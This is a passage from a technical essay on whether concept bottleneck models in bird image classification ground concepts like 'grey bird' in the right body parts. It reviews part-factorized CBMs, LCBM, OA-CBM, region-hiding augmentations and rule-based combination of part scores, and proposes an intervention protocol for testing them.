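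The agent can still give a feature the wrong name. It called one feature a fuel nozzle or car fuel inlet, although some images that activated that feature appeared to show a chainsaw handle. Stammer and colleagues recommend that people check the names, and they leave systematic verification to future work.

*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) works in the opposite direction: it changes the internal feature and then reconstructs the picture. A model receives images with high and low activation, a map of the active area, and reconstructions made after lowering and raising the feature. It writes one sentence describing the visual property that fits all this evidence, naming a colour and body part where possible. To test the sentence, a model uses it to predict which of two new images activates the feature more.

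If raising a feature turned only the bird's back grey, "grey back" would be a better name than "grey bird". But the prediction test can distinguish between the two names only if some of the image pairs contain mixed birds.

### A protocol for partial coverage

The following procedure tests whether a "grey bird" score depends on the belly. It also applies to other colour and pattern concepts, but not to size or outline.

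1. **Choose a reading and list the parts.** Write down the correct answer for every planned edit before running the model.
2. **Select birds with all the parts visible.** Use images from outside the training set, and include several species and poses.
3. **Make every colouring.** Five parts, each grey or white, give 32 versions of each bird. They form 16 pairs that differ only in the belly.
4. **Add controls.** Change the belly to another shade of grey, and edit a background area of the same size. Have people confirm that the belly looks grey or white as intended.
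5. **Record raw scores and final answers.** Probabilities near 0 or 1 can hide large changes in the raw score.
6. **Hide parts and show them alone.** This separates redundancy from real indifference to the belly.
7. **Repeat the comparison on naturally mixed birds.** Use instance-level labels that someone has checked.

The full set of colourings is necessary because the belly decides the correct answer on different birds under each reading:

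| Reading | The other four parts | Effect of changing the belly from white to grey |
|---|---|---|
| Some part | all white | not grey → grey |
| Most parts | two grey, two white | not grey → grey |
| Every visible part | all grey | not grey → grey |

A tester who starts only with all-grey birds could mistake a detector that uses the "some part" reading for one that ignores the belly. Changing the belly on an otherwise white bird distinguishes the two detectors.

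The results support different conclusions:

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Changing the belly has no effect in any of the 16 pairs, other parts do have an effect, and naturally mixed birds agree | Partial coverage |
| The belly has some effect, but consistently too little to change the answer where it should | Partial coverage in a weaker form |
| Hiding the belly has no effect, but the belly alone can produce the score | Redundancy; the belly is covered |
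| The belly matters only in pairs where a different reading makes it decisive | The detector uses a different reading |
| The control edits have as much effect as the real ones | The test is inconclusive |

Real scores nearly always move a little, so "no effect" needs a margin. Changing the belly should move the score no more than the control edits do, and much less than changing the parts the detector uses. A small sample can also miss an effect. If changing the belly alters the answer for none of 100 independently chosen birds, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. With only ten birds, it could be as high as 26%.

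## Ways to make a model use the right parts

Researchers have tried to correct detectors that use the wrong parts by changing the labels, the architecture, the loss, the concept vocabulary or the training images. The CUB audit already covered two of these changes, instance-level labels and small receptive fields, and each helped only partly. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that restricting a score to small patches makes it possible to measure the score's grounding but doesn't guarantee that the score is grounded. The other remedies mostly target part substitution, and they can leave a whole-object concept as partial as before. One of them probably makes the concept partial by design.

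### Giving each concept its own part

Ramachandram's part-factorized CBM limits what each concept score can read. It works in five steps:

1. A frozen vision transformer, DINOv3, computes features for 1,024 patches on a 32 by 32 grid.
2. A small network called the foreground gate estimates how likely each patch is to be on the bird.
3. Twelve part queries, one each for the beak, belly, wing and so on, distribute attention over the patches. A query is a learned vector that the model compares with each patch's features.
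4. For each query, the model averages the patch features, weighted by attention. The result is that part's token.
5. A fixed map assigns every part concept to one token. The "grey belly" score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the belly token, and no other token enters into it.

The attention that query $p$ pays to patch $n$ is a softmax over patches of

$$S_{pn} = \frac{q_p \cdot k_n}{\sqrt d} + \log g_n - \frac{\lVert u_n - \mu_p \rVert^2}{2\sigma_p^2}.$$

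The first term compares the query with the patch's features. The second uses the gate's estimate $g_n$, so a patch of sky gets almost no weight. The third, the spatial prior, lowers a patch's weight as its position $u_n$ gets further from the part's expected position $\mu_p$. $\mu_p$ starts at the part's average keypoint position, and training adjusts both it and the width $\sigma_p$.

Ramachandram argues that the prior is needed because the concept loss is the same no matter which query covers which part, so without a prior the queries tend to collapse onto one spot. This is slightly too strong, because the fixed map gives the belly query the belly's labels, which should be easiest to predict from the belly. But that signal is weak if the labels can be predicted almost as well from the head.

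The prior spreads the queries out without reliably placing them on the right anatomy. That is the job of the alignment loss, which applies only to images with keypoints. It penalises the distance between a part's keypoint and the centre of its attention, $\sum_n A_{pn} u_n$, where $A_{pn}$ is the attention after the softmax. (A map split between the head and the tail could also have its centre on the back, so another term rewards concentrated attention.) Very few keypoints turn out to be enough for a large improvement:

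| Training images with keypoints for alignment | Pointing accuracy | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 86.4% |
| About 27 (0.5%) | 52.8% | 88.5% |
| All | 70.4% | 88.9% |

Ramachandram shows one photograph at every level of annotation. Without alignment, the model already places the beak and eye roughly correctly, but its attention for the tail and belly drifts towards the head. With 27 annotated images, it places all six plotted parts correctly.

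Species accuracy is 2.5 points lower in the first row than in the last, although he describes it as staying within a point of a fully supervised baseline throughout. Better grounding therefore came with slightly better accuracy here. In the first row, the model names 86.4% of the birds correctly even though its attention is nearly always in the wrong place, which shows how little species accuracy reveals about where the model attends.

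The annotation takes little work, but someone has to supply a list of parts and decide which part each concept belongs to. Ramachandram thinks the method suits images with one object in a fairly standard pose, such as birds, faces and cars. Joint training can also store species information in the concept scores. To get scores that faithfully reflect the named attribute, he recommends training the class predictor separately, which lowers both species accuracy and pointing accuracy.

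The model's grounding still needs testing by intervening on the image. The alignment loss trains attention towards keypoints, and the pointing test measures how far attention is from them, so the large gain is partly a gain on the training objective. Ramachandram corrects all the concept scores for one part and measures the effect on the predicted species, which tests how the class predictor uses the scores. He doesn't hide or recolour any part of the bird.

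The guarantee also applies only to which tokens a score reads, not to which pixels shaped those tokens. Replacing the head token leaves the "grey belly" score unchanged because the score never reads that token. Repainting the head in the photograph could still change the score, because DINOv3 mixes information between patches before any query reads them, so the new colour can alter the features stored at the belly. This is the metonymy problem again. A simple test would be to recolour the head and measure how much the "grey belly" score changes.

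### Which part gets the colour of the whole bird?

The fixed map works well for "belly colour" but has no suitable token for "primary colour". Ramachandram gives only the size and shape attributes a token of their own, computed by a global query that has no spatial prior and can attend to the whole bird. The model therefore has to predict primary colour from one of the part tokens.

He doesn't state which token that is, but his attribute counts narrow it down. The GitHub user jayelm (2019) published a list of all 312 attribute names, which makes it possible to count how many name each part. For most tokens the count matches Ramachandram's number exactly, as long as "bill" goes to the beak and the 11 head patterns go to the crown. Three tokens have attributes left over:

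| Part token | Attributes that read it | Attributes that name the part | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wing | 39 | 24 | 15 |
| Back | 34 | 19 | 15 |
| Belly | 34 | 19 | 15 |

Three groups of 15 attributes, for upperparts colour, underparts colour and primary colour, remain to be matched with the back, belly and wing. The obvious guess is that upperparts colour goes with the back and underparts colour with the belly, which would leave primary colour for the wing. This is an inference from the counts, and primary colour could equally go with the back or the belly.

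If the backbone kept parts separate, a concept score based on a single part token would necessarily cover only part of the object. A model whose "primary colour is grey" score depended only on the wing token could still score perfectly on a pointing test for wings. Mixing in the backbone might reduce the problem, because the wing token can contain some information about the belly. This leakage could therefore help "primary colour is grey" even though it undermines "grey wing", but relying on it would be unwise.

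The other two groups have a milder version of the problem. "Upperparts" covers the back, the wings and more, and even "head pattern" includes an eye ring, which isn't on the crown.

Sending primary colour to a global token would be an easy change, but it would only allow attention to cover every part, not require it. The global query could still put nearly all its attention on the back, and if the back predicts the label well enough, training would do little to spread that attention to other parts.

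### Steering the evidence with a loss

A softer approach lets every concept use the whole image but penalises it for relying on the wrong place. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (LCBM) does this without human concept labels or keypoints. GPT-4o wrote its concepts, most of which pair an attribute with a part, such as "black beak". LCBM has to learn where in the image each concept belongs.

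To do so, it cuts the photograph into patches and uses CLIP's similarity scores to find which concepts fit each patch best. It also learns a prototype for each concept, a vector meant to resemble the image features where the concept appears. For each patch, only the prototypes of CLIP's top few concepts (seven on CUB) are used in an auxiliary species prediction, which trains them to resemble patches that fit their concepts. The similarity between patches and prototypes then gives a target map for each concept.

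The total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \alpha \sum_k D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(V_k \,\|\, M_k\bigr) + \beta L_{\text{aux}}.$$

$V_k$ is the map of each location's influence on the score for concept $k$, and $M_k$ is the target map. A softmax turns both into probability distributions, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much they differ. $L_{\text{aux}}$ is the error of the auxiliary prediction. No term compares a concept score with a label for whether the concept is present, so the accuracy of the concept names depends heavily on CLIP having matched the patches correctly.

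On CUB, LCBM named 75.2% of species correctly, compared with 73.2% for LF-CBM and 76.5% for VLG-CBM. Its highlighted area contained the named part's annotated point for 72.4% of concepts, compared with 65.3% for LF-CBM and 53.8% for VLG-CBM. But part of that gain comes from highlighting more of the picture. LCBM's highlighted area covered 51.2% of the part's box, compared with 37.6% for LF-CBM, while the overlap divided by the combined area was only slightly higher, at 29.7% compared with 28.3%. A rough calculation from these averages puts LCBM's highlighted areas at about 1.2 times the size of the box and LF-CBM's at about 0.7 times.

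LCBM did undergo an intervention test. The team blacked out the box around the part that a concept names and measured how much of the concept's score remained:

| Images | LF-CBM | VLG-CBM | LCBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 87% | 90% | 79% |
| Animals (ImageNet) | 94% | 99% | 88% |
| Skin disease | 81% | 89% | 66% |

LCBM's scores fell most in all three rows when the part was blacked out, but on birds the average score kept about four fifths of its value. Judging by the reported ratio and difference, it fell from about 0.85 to 0.68 on CUB. The scores had passed through a sigmoid, which makes 0.5 the boundary between "present" and "absent", so the average concept still counted as present without its part. The results also compare models rather than the effects of removing different parts, so LCBM's larger fall could mean that it depends more on the belly for "grey belly", or that any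 blacked-out region disturbs it more. Blacking out an unrelated part of similar size would distinguish these explanations.

The discussion so far concerns part substitution. For a colour that covers the whole bird, matching a map could in principle do more than matching a single point, because a target spread over every grey patch would penalise a score that used only the back. But on CUB, LCBM lets each patch support only its three most similar concepts, so a belly patch might support "grey belly" and leave out a broader concept such as "grey feather".

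### Concepts written for each part

LCBM's vocabulary is part of a wider trend of replacing loose descriptions with part-attribute pairs. In *Rounded or Streamlined Head?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build their concept set from such pairs. A language model lists an object's visible parts, then the visual features of each part. The team removes near-duplicates and keeps the concepts whose match with an image is most informative about whether the image's caption fits them.

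For birds, they attached the descriptions to PartCUB-70, which has hand-drawn outlines of body parts for 70 of the CUB species. The outlines have an advantage over keypoints because they record how much of the picture a part fills. However, this remedy takes much more annotation work than one that uses 27 images with keypoints.

OA-CBM first computes a map of how well each location matches a description. One trained module makes the map less noisy by using neighbouring locations and related concepts, and another estimates the object's outline. The model multiplies the two maps to remove evidence from the background, then pools the result into a concept score. *Rounded or Streamlined Head?* reports a 30.9% overlap with the true parts, compared with 4.7% for a baseline, when the task was to find parts from their names alone with no outline of the bird supplied. That is a large improvement in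 locating parts, but it leaves plenty of room for error, and overlap doesn't measure whether repainting the belly would change the concept score.

A vocabulary of parts only helps if the parts are small enough, because a concept can also rest on only some of a single part. The bird set has eight parts: head, eye, beak, neck, body, wing, leg and tail. "Body" covers both the back and the belly. In *Rounded or Streamlined Head?*, one example concept for a group of gulls with grey backs and white bellies is "mid-gray mantle over clean white underparts". This name is more accurate than "grey bird", but a detector could match it from the mantle (the upper back) alone and still have all its evidence inside the body outline.

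### Hiding and mixing regions in training

The remedies so far need some source of information about where parts are. Region-hiding methods need none, because they only alter the training images. Hide-and-Seek hides random cells of a grid laid over each image, with a new selection each time the image comes up. Cutout blanks a single square. CutMix fills a rectangle with the matching area of another training image and mixes the two labels in proportion to area:

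$$\tilde y = \lambda\, y_A + (1-\lambda)\, y_B,$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of the picture that still comes from image A.

The two-weight "grey bird" detector shows why hiding parts should help. Once the back alone gives a margin of 5, the belly's learning signal falls to about 0.0067. If the back and the belly are each hidden independently in half the training images, only the belly is visible in a quarter of them. In those images the margin is close to 0 and the belly's signal returns to about 0.5. The average over all images is about 0.127, or 19 times the signal without hiding.

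Allen-Zhu and Li's model of cars leads to the same conclusion. In their simplest example, 10% of images showed only the second of two useful features. If each feature is hidden half the time, that share rises to 25%. Changing the visible area also makes it harder for the network to memorise these images by their random noise. Their theorems don't cover hidden regions, so this is a counting argument, not a proof.

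CutMix does something stronger, since it can create the mixed birds that a dataset lacks. Suppose a pasted rectangle gives a grey bird a white belly, and the back and belly have equal areas, so that the label is 0.5. A detector that relies on the back outputs about 0.993. The error of 0.493 pushes up the belly's weight, and the push continues until

$$w_{\text{back}}\,|h_{\text{back}}| = w_{\text{belly}}\,|h_{\text{belly}}|,$$

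which is when the two parts cancel out and the output is exactly 0.5. With hiding alone, the signal fades as soon as the belly can give a confident answer by itself, even if the back still contributes far more. In this linear detector, then, hiding makes each part sufficient while mixing makes them equal. A deep network needn't behave so neatly.

Randomly hiding or replacing regions also works less neatly on real images. If the back spans four cells of the grid and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, the whole back is hidden in only one of 16 draws on average. A CutMix rectangle may contain only sky from the second image, but the label still changes as if the rectangle had added part of a bird. In the car example, 30% of the altered images would show neither feature, so the network would have to learn from the road instead.

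A more basic limit is that hiding a part can make the label wrong. For an object category this hardly matters, because a car without visible wheels is still a car. For concepts it depends on the claim. Here "grey bird" means that every visible part is grey:

| Concept and bird | Hidden part | Label that training keeps | Correct after hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Grey bird"; grey all over | back | grey | grey |
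| "Grey bird"; grey back, white belly | belly | not grey | grey |
| "Grey belly"; grey belly | belly | grey | can't tell |

The last row describes the most harmful case. An image with the belly hidden and the label "grey belly" trains the detector to predict the label from other parts, such as the head, which is usually visible. Class-level labels already have this effect whenever a belly is out of view, and region hiding would produce many more such images. For part concepts, the loss should therefore skip a concept when its part is hidden, but this requires knowing where the part is, which removes much of the method's appeal.

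Hiding parts also trains a detector to rely on whichever parts remain. This is right for "some part is grey" and for recognising cars, but for "every part is grey", one white part should be enough to make the result negative. CutMix comes closer to "most of the visible surface is grey", because it sets labels in proportion to area, but none of the three readings would give the half-grey bird a label of 0.5.

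The evidence comes mainly from object categories. Singh and colleagues' AlexNet produced noticeably better bounding boxes after training with hidden patches, which suggests that it responded to more of each object. However, they measured only the position of the box. They did not test the effect of changing a part or use a concept score. Still, these methods take little extra compute. Distilling an ensemble can also add missing features, but it requires training several networks first. Part dropout applies the hiding idea inside a model that has part tokens. It randomly removes a part's whole feature vector so that no single part can dominate the class prediction but, like the fixed routing, it does not control which pixels shaped the other tokens.

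### Scoring each part and combining the scores

None of these methods specifies what "the bird is grey" means. The alternative is to compute it. A model would score greyness separately for each part and combine the scores by a rule that people have chosen. As in fuzzy logic, "some part is grey" can be the maximum of the visible parts' scores and "every part is grey" the minimum. For "most of the visible surface", the rule can weight each part by its area:

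$$\text{most} = \frac{\sum_{j \in V} a_j p_j}{\sum_{j \in V} a_j},$$

where $V$ is the set of visible parts, $p_j$ is the greyness score of part $j$ and $a_j$ is its visible area. A threshold then turns the result into an answer. Nothing in the training can now drop the belly from the calculation, because each rule includes it whenever it is visible. An explanation could list the parts behind a score, and a user who corrected the belly would see "grey bird" change according to a known rule.

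The accuracy of the combined score depends on the accuracy of the part scores. Suppose each of five part scores is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others. On an all-grey bird, "every part is grey" is judged correctly only if all five scores are right, which happens $0.95^5 \approx 77\%$ of the time. The same is true of "some part is grey" on an all-white bird. A majority vote would be right about 99.9% of the time on either bird. Real errors are rarely independent, since a shadow can darken the whole bird at once, but "every" and "some" will generally be more sensitive to errors than "most".

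Part substitution is a worse problem. If all five scores depend on the head, the rule combines the same evidence five times and covers only the head, though it appears to cover the whole bird. Explicit combination therefore still needs grounding. It turns partial coverage into several cases of part substitution, which is useful because most remedies and tests address substitution.

*Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025) tests explicit rules for combining concept scores across the objects in a scene, not the parts of one object. Its model finds up to a fixed number of objects, crops each one, and scores concepts for every crop and for the full image. It then combines each concept's scores by taking their maximum, their sum, the number of nonzero scores, or both the sum and that number. A fifth option keeps all the scores side by side. A linear layer predicts the class from the result.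 One benchmark, COCOLogic, has ten classes defined by logical conditions on the objects present, such as "Pair of Pets". The models with combined scores outperformed ordinary CBMs overall. This is encouraging for the general idea, but it doesn't show that the rules would work across the parts of one object, as "grey bird" would require. Neither the part-factorized CBM nor LCBM computes a whole-object colour from part scores.

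The model would need two changes to work with parts. It fills the places of missing objects with zeros, which doesn't affect a sum but would make "every part is grey" false whenever a part was out of view. It also includes the full image among the things it combines, so a maximum could come from the whole image rather than from a part. Cutting regions out before computing features is still worth keeping, because if the network receives only the pixels of the belly, the "grey belly" score can't depend on the head. However, this requires an extra pass through the network for each part, loses some context, and relies on whatever method finds the parts.

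CUB allows a simple first experiment that needs no images. Its workers labelled the colour of the back, belly, breast, wings, throat and several other parts, as well as the primary colour. A researcher could apply each rule to the part labels and check how often the result matches the workers' answer for primary colour. The "most" formula could only be approximate, because keypoints don't give the areas of parts and the outlines in PartCUB-70 don't separate the back from the belly. If no rule agreed well with the workers, the difficulty would lie partly in what people mean by "primary colour", which no change to the model could fix.
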